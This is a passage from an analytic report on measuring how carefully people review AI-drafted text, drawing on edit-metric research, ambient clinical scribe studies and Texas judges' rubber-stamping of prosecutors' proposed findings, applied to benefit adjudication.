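Accuracy of 75 percent would be too low for use without human review. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 edits are substantive and the model correctly labels 75 percent of both substantive and surface edits. It would flag 75 substantive edits and miss 25, but it would also wrongly flag 225 surface edits. An agency could use such a model to choose files for a person to read, but its raw counts would badly overstate how often adjudicators revise the substance.

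The model also sorted clinical edits by whether the source documents supported them, and agreed with clinicians on 78 percent of the edits to one model's drafts. Sorting edits this way is useful for appeals. A correction that the transcript supports suggests that the referee caught the tool's mistake. A correction with no support in the file may come from something the referee saw at the hearing, or it may be a new error.

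### Scoring each part of the decision

The simplest way for an agency to handle the one-word reversal is to compare the four parts of a decision separately, using a method that suits each, instead of giving the whole document a single score.

- **Disposition:** record the result, the amount and the dates as data fields, and check whether each is identical in the draft and the final decision.
- **Findings of fact:** list each finding as a separate statement, and count those the adjudicator added, removed or altered.
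- **Legal rule:** compare the lists of statutes and cases, then read any change in how the decision states the rule.
- **Reasoning:** split the changes into atomic edits, and have a person decide whether each affects the support for the result.

In the table, a third referee corrects the date of discharge from April 22 to April 29 and leaves the result alone.

| | Words edited | Disposition | Findings | Rule | Reasoning |
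|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | 1 | Reversed | Same | Same | Same |
| Correct the date | 1 | Same | One altered | Same | Same |
| Reword 300 words | 300 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Unlike the first column, the others distinguish a reversal from a corrected date. They also show that the deletion changed the result to a grant of benefits while the findings and reasoning still support a denial, so either the referee forgot to revise the rest or someone deleted the word by accident. A file should go back for review when the result is reversed but the reasoning is unchanged.

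The four parts are better reported side by side than combined into one weighted total. Minder and colleagues used a weighted total to score translation errors, with 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. With those weights, 25 small corrections would count as much as one reversal, so an agency would again be unable to tell from the total what had happened. Reporting the parts separately still depends on labels that people will sometimes dispute, especially for the reasoning.

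### Testing "percent retained"

Vendors of AI drafting tools may supply their own measure. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report one from the maker of an ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note:

percent retained = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the final text)

Percent retained is one minus the number of word edits (additions, substitutions and deletions) divided by the length of the final text. Despite its name, it does not measure the share of the draft that survived, because deleted words count as edits but not toward the final length. If an adjudicator only deletes words and cuts a 100-word draft to 50, the 50 deletions divided by the 50 remaining words give zero percent retained, although half the draft survived. Cutting the draft to 40 words gives minus 50 percent.

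Two simpler ratios measure what people usually want to know. Dividing the number of draft words that survive in the final text by the length of the draft gives the share of the draft that the adjudicator kept. Dividing the same number by the length of the final text gives the share of the decision that came from the AI.

| Change to a 100-word draft | Vendor's percent retained | Share of draft kept | Share of final text from draft |
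|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 50 words | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Replace 50 words | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Add 100 words | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The error also occurs in less extreme cases. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added about 18,000 words to drafts totaling about 45,000 and deleted about 2,300. They kept 95 percent of the drafted text, but the vendor's formula would put retention below 70 percent. The formula would also overstate how much adjudicators edit when they trim long drafts, and it would give a retention rate of 99.9 percent for the referee who reversed the case.

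### Whether edit counts track mental effort

An edit count might indicate how hard the adjudicator worked, even if it reveals little about what changed. The best evidence on this comes from post-editing, in which translators correct machine output. Researchers in that field use the three kinds of effort that Hans Krings distinguished in 2001. Moorkens's *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing* explains how studies measure each one.

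- **Technical effort** is the number of edits, which researchers often approximate with TER.
- **Temporal effort** is the time spent, often expressed as words per second.
- **Cognitive effort** is the mental work, which researchers infer from pauses, eye movements or people thinking aloud.

Edit distance measures technical effort, while rubber-stamping is mostly a lack of cognitive effort. The two kinds of effort are related, but not closely enough to substitute one for the other. Devatine and Abraham analyzed five translators' corrections to 1,047 passages. Character edit distance correlated strongly with keystrokes, at 0.82 to 0.91 depending on the translator, but less strongly with time, at 0.55 to 0.73. Squaring the correlations with time shows that edit distance accounted for 30 to 53 percent of the variation in time.

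Their other experiment is closer to an adjudicator's work. Four accounting experts each corrected 200 AI-written answers, using reference material that contained the right information. Editing time had a correlation of 0.68 with character edit distance, 0.42 with TER and 0.71 with the compression measure. The last figure rose to 0.81 when the researchers added the reference material to the draft side of the comparison, so that pasted passages no longer counted as new writing. A paragraph that a referee pasted from a statute would also be miscounted as new writing if the comparison left out the statute.

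Professional editors show a similar gap. Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, timed eight of them as they corrected sentences, many of which software had already corrected once. A model based on sentence length and the number and type of edits explained about a third of the variation in editing time (its predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times). The researchers concluded that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting takes considerable effort. An edit count misses that effort when the editor changes nothing.

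Some findings are more favorable. *Correlations of perceived post-editing effort with measurements of actual effort* (Moorkens, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work on English-to-French translation in which TER correlated well with both productivity and cognitive effort. It also cites a study in which translators rated long passages poorly even when the passages needed few edits, perhaps because length alone makes checking harder.

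Asking people how much work a draft needs is no substitute for measuring the changes they make. In a study by Moorkens and colleagues, six experienced translators rated 80 machine-translated passages by how much effort they would take to fix, and all six agreed on only 13. When four of them later did the editing, their predictions matched their actual effort only moderately.

People also edit differently. *QE4PE* (2025), an experiment that highlighted possible errors for translators, found that editing speed depended more on the individual translator than on the kind of highlighting. A referee who makes few edits may simply write tersely or tolerate clumsy prose, so an agency would learn more by comparing referees with their own past work than with each other.

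These results probably overstate how well edit counts would track effort in appeals. A translator has the source sentence beside the translation, and most of the work ends in either a visible correction or a quick decision to leave the sentence alone. But a referee may spend half an hour comparing a draft with exhibits and find nothing to fix.

### Human contribution as information

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, take a different route, through information theory. They ask how much of the information in a finished text came from the person. The information in a text *y* is its surprise value to a language model, I(*y*) = −log p(*y*), so an unlikely text contains more information than a predictable one. The calculation then repeats this with the person's input *x* supplied to the model, which gives I(*y* | *x*). The drop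 in surprise is the person's share:

human contribution = [I(*y*) − I(*y* | *x*)] ÷ I(*y*)

If a text contains 1,000 bits of information, but only 300 once the model has the person's input, the human contribution is 70 percent. When annotators compared pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1, their judgment of which had more human input matched the formula 96 percent of the time.

This measure suits questions of authorship better than questions of review. A choice between granting and denying benefits carries one bit if both are equally likely, and a reversal that happens in one case out of 20 carries only about 4.3 bits. Even at one bit per word, a 1,200-word decision would contain 1,200 bits, so a referee's most important contribution, reversing the outcome, would barely affect the score. A referee who checked everything and agreed would score zero. Xie and colleagues limit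 their claim to information in the input, and warn that people may find ways to inflate their scores.

### What a minimum-edit target would reward

An agency worried about rubber-stamping might require adjudicators to change at least 5 percent of the words in each draft, or 60 words in a 1,200-word decision. If the draft uses "claimant" 60 times, an adjudicator could meet the target in a few seconds by replacing it with "worker", without reading the draft. A language model could restyle a few paragraphs just as quickly. But an adjudicator who studied the file and corrected only one wrong date would miss the target.

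Cosmetic edits can do harm. A referee looking for easy synonyms might change "discharged" to "laid off," which in unemployment law suggests a lack of work rather than misconduct. This unnecessary edit would make the decision contradict itself.

A minimum-edit rule would also cause the agency to lose a useful warning sign. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that clinicians leave unedited to detect early changes in their vigilance. Better drafts can produce the same trend, but the measure is still somewhat useful while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Under a minimum-edit rule, the unedited share would fall to almost zero whether or not anyone read more carefully.

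Requiring substantive revisions instead would make gaming harder but would not prevent it, because a referee could add an undisputed finding to every decision. A better check is to have someone compare a sample of edits with the case file. Minder and colleagues describe a labeling scheme for translation that sorts edits into good corrections, superfluous changes and changes that introduce an error. If superfluous changes rose after an agency introduced a target while good corrections stayed flat, the agency would know that the target had increased editing without increasing review.

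## What studies of AI-drafted clinical notes found

Hospitals already have tens of thousands of AI-drafted notes along with the versions that clinicians signed. Most of the drafts in these studies come from ambient scribes, and clinicians edit and sign them much as a referee would edit and sign a draft decision.

The notes in these studies have up to four main sections. The history of present illness covers what the patient reports, the physical exam covers what the clinician found, and the results section covers test results. The assessment and plan gives the diagnosis, the reasoning behind it and the next steps, so it is the part of a note most like the reasoning and disposition of a benefit decision.

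### How much doctors changed at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try an ambient scribe and produced 7,545 notes with it. Taylor and colleagues could get note-by-note editing data from the vendor for only 960 of these notes. In the median note, doctors changed 9.0 percent of the words. They signed 143 notes, or 14.9 percent, without editing them. The 9.0 percent figure is rough because it relies on the vendor's flawed retention formula, but the flaw does not affect the count of unedited notes.

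Doctors varied widely in how much they edited the drafts. One changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent, a difference that an office-wide average would hide. Specialty may explain part of the gap. The median change was 8.3 percent in family practice and 34.4 percent among ear, nose and throat doctors, although the second figure comes from only 21 notes. But notes within family practice also ranged from no change to 63.5 percent.

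The doctors also rated 356 of their own drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found at least one problem in 114 drafts, about a third. Omissions were the most common (18 percent of drafts), followed by invented content (11.5 percent) and real remarks that the tool included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person (9.3 percent). In 19 drafts, or 5.3 percent, a doctor judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

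The researchers did not link the error ratings to the editing data note by note, so the two results together do not show that doctors signed flawed notes without reading them. If errors were as common in the 143 untouched notes as in the rated drafts, about 46 of those notes contained an error and about eight contained a serious one. But doctors who read closely would mostly leave correct drafts alone, so errors may have been rarer in the untouched notes. Doctors edited 85 percent of the notes, and every flawed draft could have been among them. All 143 untouched notes could also have been flawed.

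The error rate is uncertain too, because the doctors whose vigilance was in question also rated the drafts. If a doctor overlooked an invented symptom while filling in the survey, the draft counted as correct. The true share of flawed drafts could therefore be higher than a third.

*A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* also reports light editing. It compares 64 AI-drafted therapy notes with their edited versions and finds that most of the wording remained, a result as ambiguous as the one from UC Davis.

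### Three editing profiles at UC Irvine

A much larger dataset comes from the University of California, Irvine, where clinicians used a scribe made by Abridge. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the draft and final versions of 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians. To test whether clinicians replace patients' everyday words with medical ones, the researchers built a dictionary of 71,386 pairs, such as "high blood pressure" and "hypertension," and counted how often each kind of term appeared before and after editing.

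Everyday terms fell by 28.1 percent and medical terms by 29.1 percent, so clinicians were evidently cutting text far more than translating it. Direct swaps from the dictionary accounted for only about 1.2 percent of the everyday terms they deleted.

The researchers then grouped the 207 clinicians who had written more than 10 sections each. They used k-means clustering, which sorts similar people into a chosen number of groups. They compared clinicians on the average change in everyday terms and the share of sections with no change.

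| Editing profile | Clinicians | Average change in medical terms per section | Sections with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-intensity | 28 (13.5%) | −142.1 | 1.7% |
| Moderate | 175 (84.5%) | −19.2 | 5.5% |
| Minimal | 4 (1.9%) | 0.0 | 100% |

In the last row, "no change" means only that the counts of terminology stayed the same. A clinician who corrected a dose from 500 milligrams to 50 would not alter the count. The four minimal editors may therefore have made edits, including important ones, so the row does not establish that they rubber-stamped the drafts.

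The four clinicians clearly worked differently from their colleagues, since luck is not a plausible explanation for their record. Moderate editors left the terminology unchanged in 5.5 percent of sections. Each of the 207 clinicians had at least 11 sections. If sections were independent, the chance of a moderate editor leaving the terminology unchanged in 11 in a row would be 0.055¹¹, or less than one in a trillion. The four may have signed notes without reading them, or spoken during visits in a way that gave the tool clear material. They may also have used the tool only for sections it drafted well, since clinicians at Irvine could choose which sections to insert into a note.

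*Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) began with 98,331 pairs of draft and final sections from Irvine and excluded 32,034 because the final text was empty. Some of those gaps may be missing data, but others may be drafts that clinicians decided not to use. Discarding a draft is a complete rejection, so excluding discarded drafts makes clinicians look more accepting than they were. All research of this kind faces this problem. An agency should count a decision that a referee rewrites from scratch as a rejected draft, or its figures will also overstate acceptance.

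### What clinicians changed, and why

Counting terms gives little idea of what an edit was for, so Guo and colleagues sampled 200 edited notes by 73 Irvine clinicians and labeled 713 edits by content. Each edit could have several labels.

| Content of the edit | Share of 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
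| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Medical terminology and abbreviations | 11.6% |
| Identity and demographics | 8.8% |
| Certainty and politeness | 7.2% |

Most edits changed clinical content. In one, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 milligrams. This edit is better evidence of engagement than any edit distance, because someone only polishing the prose would have no reason to supply a dose.

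The table probably understates surface edits. The coding scheme had labels for certainty, politeness and terminology but none for shortening or rearranging text, although the researchers identified reorganizing and condensing as one of the five main patterns. Agreement between the coders was only moderate. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it provides no estimate of how many notes they left unchanged.

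An edit to clinical content is not always a correction either. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds detail to a statement that was already true. For Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 Irvine clinicians explained why they edit. The researchers grouped the answers into four motives:

- **Accuracy:** 17 clinicians described correcting factual errors. One draft had given a spouse's organ transplant to the patient.
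- **Specialist detail:** 25 added the precision that their field expects, such as the activity level of a rheumatic disease.
- **Billing and legal protection:** 25 edited to meet the demands of insurers, coders or possible lawsuits.
- **Professional style:** 26 wanted the note to read like a clinician's record rather than a transcript.

These are counts of people, not edits, and 27 of the 30 had used the tool in more than 50 visits, so the sample included few clinicians who tried it and gave up. Still, the motives make any edit log harder to interpret. A surgeon who adds that a patient had weeks of physical therapy may be correcting an omission, satisfying an insurer's conditions for an operation, or both, and the edit looks the same in every case. A referee might likewise add a sentence about a witness's credibility because the draft had misjudged the witness, or because decisions without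 such a sentence tend to be sent back on appeal.

### When editing adds the problem

The change-rate formula in an earlier section includes *f*, the share of correct drafts that a reviewer needlessly changes. Two studies from Irvine suggest that *f* is above zero, although both need careful reading.

In their study of stigmatizing language, Zhou and colleagues searched 66,297 pairs of draft and edited sections for 251 terms that earlier research had linked to judging or blaming patients. The share of sections with at least one such term rose from 21.4 percent in the drafts to 24.0 percent after editing. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed all the terms from 2,371 sections that had some.

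The words "states" and "apparently" together account for about three-quarters of the net rise in mentions. "States" may be quite neutral, as in "the patient states that the pain is worse." The most common term on the list, before and after editing, was "control," which doctors also use when writing about blood pressure or blood sugar. Clinicians rarely added plainly judgmental terms. They added "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian," meaning a patient who recounts their history badly, 11 times.

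"Apparently" deserves more attention because it can cast doubt on what someone said. If a referee changes "the claimant called in on two of the days" to "the claimant apparently called in on two of the days," the decision now expresses disbelief without a finding on credibility.

The other study concerns hedging, the use of words such as "likely" or "possibly" to express doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences before and after clinicians reworded them. In the reworded passages, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. Of the 6,568 sections where these edits could be scored for direction, 52 percent became less certain, 38 percent more certain, and the rest showed no net shift.

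Length explains much of the rise in hedges. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section before editing to 5.45 afterwards, or about 43 percent, while the number of hedging terms grew by 49 percent, so the rate per word barely changed. The researchers' list also includes "or" and "if," which often express no doubt, and it contains 386 terms that signal uncertainty but only 46 that signal certainty. Longer text would therefore tend to score as less certain even if the writer's confidence had not changed.

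Some of the hedges surely corrected the draft. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that the draft sometimes stated a diagnosis as fact when they had said "possibly" during the visit. The most frequent swap in the hedging study, from "likely" to "possibly," may have restored what the clinician meant. In a benefit decision, someone would have to check the testimony to judge whether such a swap was right.

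Even when reviewers edit freely, their changes may not improve the draft. In a simulation reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), independent raters found no significant gain in the quality of care after supervising physicians edited the notes.

### Facts that the tool never had

In June and July 2025, doctors in a Melbourne emergency department used an ambient scribe for 248 patients. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* reports that the doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted nothing from at least half of the notes.

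This could mean that doctors noticed what was missing but not what was false, since fixing a false statement usually means deleting or replacing it. It could also mean that few drafts contained false statements. UC Davis doctors found invented or misplaced content in at most 21 percent of drafts. If the Melbourne tool was similar, most of its notes had nothing false to delete or replace.

The Melbourne researchers also checked whether each addition matched something in the transcript of the visit. Of 872 additions, 722 did, so the tool had received the information and left it out. The other 150, or 17 percent, had no match. Those facts may have come from the doctor's memory, an examination that nobody described aloud, or a test result that arrived later.

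The study estimated that the tool saved a doctor of average typing speed 7.1 hours across all the notes. This assumes that doctors read every draft in full at 238 words a minute, but the researchers did not observe how long doctors spent reading. If doctors skimmed, the tool saved more time than estimated, but they also checked the notes less, so the process could be less safe than the estimate implies.

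Edits that the tool's source material does not support are also common in a much larger dataset. Jeong and colleagues, several of whom work at Abridge, examined edits to the assessment and plan from 30,000 visits in more than 50 specialties. They estimate that over 45 percent of edited notes contain at least one such edit. This is closer to the Melbourne result than the two percentages suggest, because Melbourne doctors made about 3.5 additions per note. If each addition had an independent 17 percent chance of lacking support, nearly half of the notes would contain at least one unsupported addition.

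Jeong and colleagues label edits by support, clinical content and personal preference. They also sort clinical edits into five categories by purpose, each with a rough counterpart in benefit decisions. The examples below are invented.

| Purpose of a clinical edit | Counterpart in a benefit decision | Substantive revision? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a factual error | Change three unexplained absences to one | Yes |
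| Restore an omission | Add a finding that the worker had a doctor's letter | Yes |
| Condense | Shorten the summary of testimony | Only if a finding or reason disappears |
| Adjust specificity | Replace "poor attendance" with the dates missed | Yes, if the dates are new findings |
| Adjust confidence | Change "the worker quit" to "the worker probably quit" | Yes |

The taxonomy was meant for choosing which edits to train a model on. Jeong and colleagues trained three models on simulated edits to hospital summaries. When trained on all the edits, the models included more of what clinicians would write but also more statements that the patient's records did not support. Removing unsupported edits from the training data largely prevented the increase in unsupported statements. If an agency sends corrections back to a vendor, a drafting tool trained on a referee's unsupported additions could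 similarly learn to invent findings.

### Watching for a change in vigilance

A single editing rate is hard to interpret, but a change in the rate can at least prompt questions. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking both the share of notes that clinicians edit heavily and the share they leave unedited.

Augusto Garcia-Agundez and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) set out a monitoring method in *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (2026). According to Jeong and colleagues, this line of work uses lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances as coarse indicators of whether clinicians are making medically meaningful edits, without identifying what content they changed. Lexical distance is based on counting word edits, semantic distance is based on comparing embeddings, and clinical distance is meant to capture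 changes in medical content.

Jinoos Yazdany, a coauthor of the paper who directs AI monitoring at UCSF, described a patient with serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus in *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), a talk at a National Academies workshop. The doctor and patient agreed to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting the draft means changing one word, so the lexical distance would be tiny. The semantic distance might also be small, because embeddings poorly capture one-word reversals of meaning, such as a deleted "not." A clinical distance could register the correction if it compared the instruction attached to each drug.

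Measuring several distances is useful because one can change while another doesn't. If clinicians kept polishing the prose but stopped checking the medicine, the lexical distance would hold steady while the clinical distance fell, and a hospital that tracked only the amount of editing would miss the change. If both distances fell, better drafts could again be the reason. In a talk, Yazdany treated changes in editing separately for the history and for the assessment and plan. A similar separation makes sense for decisions, because a referee might keep correcting the facts but stop questioning the reasoning.

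Any such monitor needs a rule for when a change is large enough to investigate. A common one in quality control is to look into any figure more than three standard deviations from its normal level. If a reviewer normally leaves a share *p* of drafts untouched, the standard deviation in a month with *n* drafts is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

A doctor who signs 100 notes a month and normally leaves 15 percent of them untouched would trigger the alarm at about 26 percent. A referee who normally leaves the same share untouched but issues only 30 decisions a month would not trigger it until about 35 percent. The referee's untouched share could therefore double to 30 percent and still usually go undetected in any one month. An agency would have to pool several months of decisions to detect the change, which would delay the finding.

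An alarm also doesn't show whether reviewers have become less careful or the drafts have improved. Rating a sample of drafts for errors at the same time would help distinguish the two, and it need not take long. At UC Davis, entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds. If the share of untouched drafts rose while the error rate stayed level, less careful review would be the more likely explanation. Reviewers cannot rate their own drafts for this purpose, because a doctor who had stopped reading carefully would also report fewer errors, and the drafts would appear to have improved.

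### From the clinic to the tribunal

In the clinical study closest to adjudication, resident doctors had to rely on the file, like an official deciding a claim on paper. Instead of a scribe, the study used a tool at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, that drafted summaries of hospital stays from the written record. Small and colleagues gave 10 residents 10 minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve a summary, without telling them whether a doctor or the AI had written it.

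Editors changed 31.5 percent of the text in the AI-drafted summaries and 44.8 percent in the doctor-drafted ones. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. They rated the AI-drafted summaries as more complete but also as containing more confabulations, meaning invented or erroneous statements. The doctor-drafted version had fewer confabulations in 26 percent of comparisons and the AI-drafted version had fewer in 9.5 percent, with the rest tied. The AI drafts therefore received less editing and ended up with more confabulations, though most of these were minor.

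The residents did not know which summaries were AI-generated, so deference to a machine cannot easily explain this result. They may have found the AI's errors harder to spot, or the AI's drafts may have contained more errors. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and it summarized summaries, a method that often put events in the wrong order. Its error rate is therefore a poor guide to current tools. Still, a low edit rate can accompany a worse final text, in other fields as well as in medicine.

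The scribe studies apply less well to adjudication, partly because a clinician may properly add facts remembered from the visit, so an unsupported edit to a clinical note often reflects useful knowledge. A Nevada referee also attends the hearing, but an adjudicator must decide on the record, so any new fact in the decision should have a source in the transcript or the exhibits. An unsupported edit to a decision is therefore a reason to check the file. Some of these edits will have innocent explanations, but their share would still be a more useful warning sign for an agency than for a hospital.

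Memory also helps more with a scribe's typical errors, such as recording someone else's transplant as the patient's, than with the wrong statutes and overlooked documents that appeared in Nevada's tests. Even if clinicians catch most of their scribes' errors, referees may not catch as many of the errors in their drafts.

Clinicians in these studies could also often decline to use the tool. All 31 doctors at UC Davis were volunteers, and in Melbourne only 20 of the 63 doctors with access used it. Volunteers may trust the drafts more than their colleagues do, or they may watch a new tool more closely, so it is unclear whether relying on volunteers raises or lowers the editing rates. If an agency sent every case through the tool, its editing rates would also reflect adjudicators who would rather write their own decisions.

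Some clinicians decline only part of the draft. Yazdany does not use the scribe for the assessment and plan, because "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking." This is a stronger objection than the possibility of missed errors. A referee may discover while writing out the reasons for a denial that they do not hold together, but may not notice this when reading a fluent draft. Comparing drafts with final texts cannot detect this loss, because the reasoning the referee would have done while writing appears in neither version.

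A note also has no disposition. None of the instructions in its plan decides the whole case, so the scribe studies have no equivalent of an outcome-change rate. Notes can't be appealed either. Patients may spot mistakes in them, but no losing party has a reason to contest the text before a higher body. Taylor and colleagues rated drafts rather than signed notes, and the Irvine researchers compared the wording of drafts and signed notes without checking either against what happened at the visit. These studies therefore measure how much clinicians changed, but not how many errors remained after they signed. The 14.9 percent unedited rate at UC Davis should not become a benchmark for referees, because nobody knows whether it reflects good or bad review.

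The two fields overlap in disability claims, where medical notes are evidence. The workshop at which Yazdany spoke was about Social Security disability evaluations, and the agenda in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026) includes a session on adjudicators' experiences with AI medical records. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, emergency physician John Lee warned there about "laundered history", in which a scribe makes an error, the doctor signs the note, and the next AI summary treats the error as confirmed medical history. If an agency then used AI to draft the disability decision, the draft would repeat the error and cite the signed note as its source, and an adjudicator who checked the draft against the file would find that they agreed.

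## Signs that a decision was signed without being read

A case file can hold evidence about how a judge reviewed a draft that comparing it with the signed decision would miss, such as the date the judge signed or a mistake that a careful reader should have noticed. The most detailed study of such evidence, *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings* (Steiker, Marcus and Posel, 2018), examines death penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, where prosecutors rather than AI wrote the drafts that judges signed.

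### What Harris County judges did with prosecutors' drafts

A prisoner under a death sentence in Texas can challenge the conviction or sentence by applying for a writ of habeas corpus. These applications often depend on facts that never came out at trial, such as the defense lawyer's failure to investigate the prisoner's mental illness. State law requires both sides to propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. The trial judge then makes written findings and recommends whether to grant relief. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision, but it gives "almost total deference" to the judge's findings about past events, and federal courts also defer to them, so a wrong finding can survive every later stage of the case.

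Steiker and colleagues gathered the county's files from 1995 onward and found enough documents to compare the prosecutors' proposal with the judge's order for 199 sets of findings. Of these, 191 came from contested cases, in which the prosecutors had opposed relief.

| In the 191 contested sets | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Findings and conclusions that prosecutors proposed | 21,275 | |
| Those that judges adopted word for word | 20,261 | 95% |
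| Sets in which judges adopted every one | 183 | 96% |
| Sets in which judges also kept the prosecutors' heading | 167 | 87% |

The 95 percent figure overstates how selective the judges were, because almost all the rejected findings came from eight sets. In the other 183, judges adopted every proposed finding. Usually they signed the last page of a document still titled as the prosecution's proposal. In 16 sets they made cosmetic changes, such as a new title or a different order. Judges recommended denying relief in 185 of the 191 sets and wrote their own findings in only two of those. Of the 40 judges with complete records, 34 had adopted every proposed finding in every case.

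Looking only at headings would have missed some of this. In Dexter Johnson's case, the judge signed a document titled as the trial court's own findings. When the researchers compared it line by line with the prosecutor's proposal, they found the same text, unusual font and numbering mistake, but not the prosecutor's signature block.

The count can also miss partial reading. One judge, whom the study counts as adopting everything, crossed out two references to a search of prison cells, in findings 75 and 76 of a set of 113, and so had evidently read at least that far.

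### Dates and surviving mistakes

The prosecutor in Johnson's case filed 61 findings and conclusions, and the judge signed them the same day. Another judge signed 169 the day they were filed, although the record included a four-day hearing. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed the prosecutors' proposal on May 19, 2006, six days before they filed it.

McGowen's case also exposes a weakness in the timing evidence, because a judge who signs a text before anyone has filed it must have received it some other way. Steiker and colleagues found handwritten notes in other files suggesting that prosecutors gave judges copies directly. One prosecutor asked a clerk not to send a proposal up to the judge, adding "I will give judge a copy." Another reminded a judge about a case and enclosed an extra copy. If judges often received drafts privately, they had longer to read them than the filing dates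 imply. That would have been unfair to the prisoners, but it would make a same-day signature weaker evidence of haste. The county's records are also incomplete, and the dates in its computer system sometimes conflict with the stamps on the documents.

Some judges signed before the defense had filed its own proposal, which private copies cannot explain. Ray Freeney's judge did so 13 days before the deadline. In *Ex parte Thompson*, a judge who was not presiding over the case signed the state's proposal ten days before the defense filed. She later withdrew the findings as "signed in error," but by then the presiding judge had signed an identical copy. Another judge signed a set of 38 and wrote on it by hand, "I think I've previously signed this."

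The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* describes a similar case outside Harris County. In Juan Castillo's case in Bexar County, the appeals court ordered the trial court to resolve a claim of false testimony. Prosecutors submitted proposed findings two days later. The judge adopted them the next day, changing only the signature line, and gave the defense no chance to respond.

Some uncorrected mistakes are stronger evidence than others that a judge didn't read the draft. One judge signed 99 findings with numbering errors, including one just above the signature line. This is modest evidence, because a judge concentrating on the substance may not care about numbering. In Anthony Medina's case, the 254 findings misspelled the name of one of his trial lawyers throughout, as "Mullin" instead of "Millin." This is stronger evidence, because a judge who compared the findings with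 the trial record would have repeatedly seen the correct spelling.

Medina's findings also conflicted with the trial record. His lead trial lawyer had sworn that he deliberately left out records of Medina's good behavior in jail because juries are rarely impressed by such an argument. But the defense had made that argument to the jury, and prosecutors had objected that no evidence supported it. The draft findings nevertheless treated the lawyer's statement as credible, and the judge signed them. This works like an unplanned version of a planted-error test. James Marcus, who co-wrote the study, represents Medina in federal court, so his account is not neutral, but it can be checked against the trial transcript.

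### Why contested cases make the pattern stronger evidence

An adjudicator may leave a draft unchanged because it was good, but that explanation is much less plausible in Harris County, where the drafts came from prosecutors who were trying to win and the prisoners' lawyers had submitted opposing evidence. Even a judge who agreed that a prisoner should lose would probably still side with the defense on an occasional point, or soften a sentence that overstated the state's case.

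If judges working independently would have rejected just one proposed finding in 1,000, the chance of their accepting 20,000 in a row would be 0.999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 500 million. The real odds are far less extreme because many findings depend on each other. For example, a judge who believes one witness may accept 30 findings that rest on that witness's word. Even so, 183 complete adoptions are very hard to explain if judges weighed each finding.

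The judges' treatment of the other side's drafts also suggests that they signed without reading. Steiker and colleagues could confirm only three contested cases since 1995 in which a judge adopted the prisoner's proposed findings. The edit distance between one draft and one decision can't reveal this imbalance.

The article includes no reply from the judges or prosecutors. Their best defense is probably that the judges read the files, agreed with the state, and saw no point in rewriting a text that already expressed their view. This may well be true in some cases. Steiker and colleagues acknowledge that the judges were under pressure, since Texas trial judges have no law clerks to help with long orders and the county sent more than 50 people to death row between 1999 and 2003. They add that judges face partisan elections and that higher courts accept the findings anyway. But the defense doesn't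 work for judges who signed before the prisoner's lawyers had filed.

The judges' agreement with the state on the result also says little about whether they read what they signed, since many of the applications may have deserved to fail. At least one, Martin Draughon's, deserved to succeed. He offered expert evidence that the fatal bullet had ricocheted, which supported his claim that he had fired over the crowd. The trial judge signed the state's findings against him without holding a hearing. A federal court later held one, heard evidence that contradicted those findings, and granted relief.

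A 96 percent rate of complete adoption would be much weaker evidence against a benefits referee than against these judges, because an AI drafting tool is not a party to the case. The dates and the conflicts with the record apply better to AI drafts. Typing mistakes will be less useful, because language models seldom misspell a name or misnumber a list. Their typical errors include invented quotations and misdescribed cases, and two federal judges issued orders with such errors in 2025.

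### Two federal orders that outsiders corrected

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about its errors, and the judge withdrew the opinion the next day. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed the errors in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that the cited sources did not contain, attributed quotations to court decisions that did not include them, and said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them.

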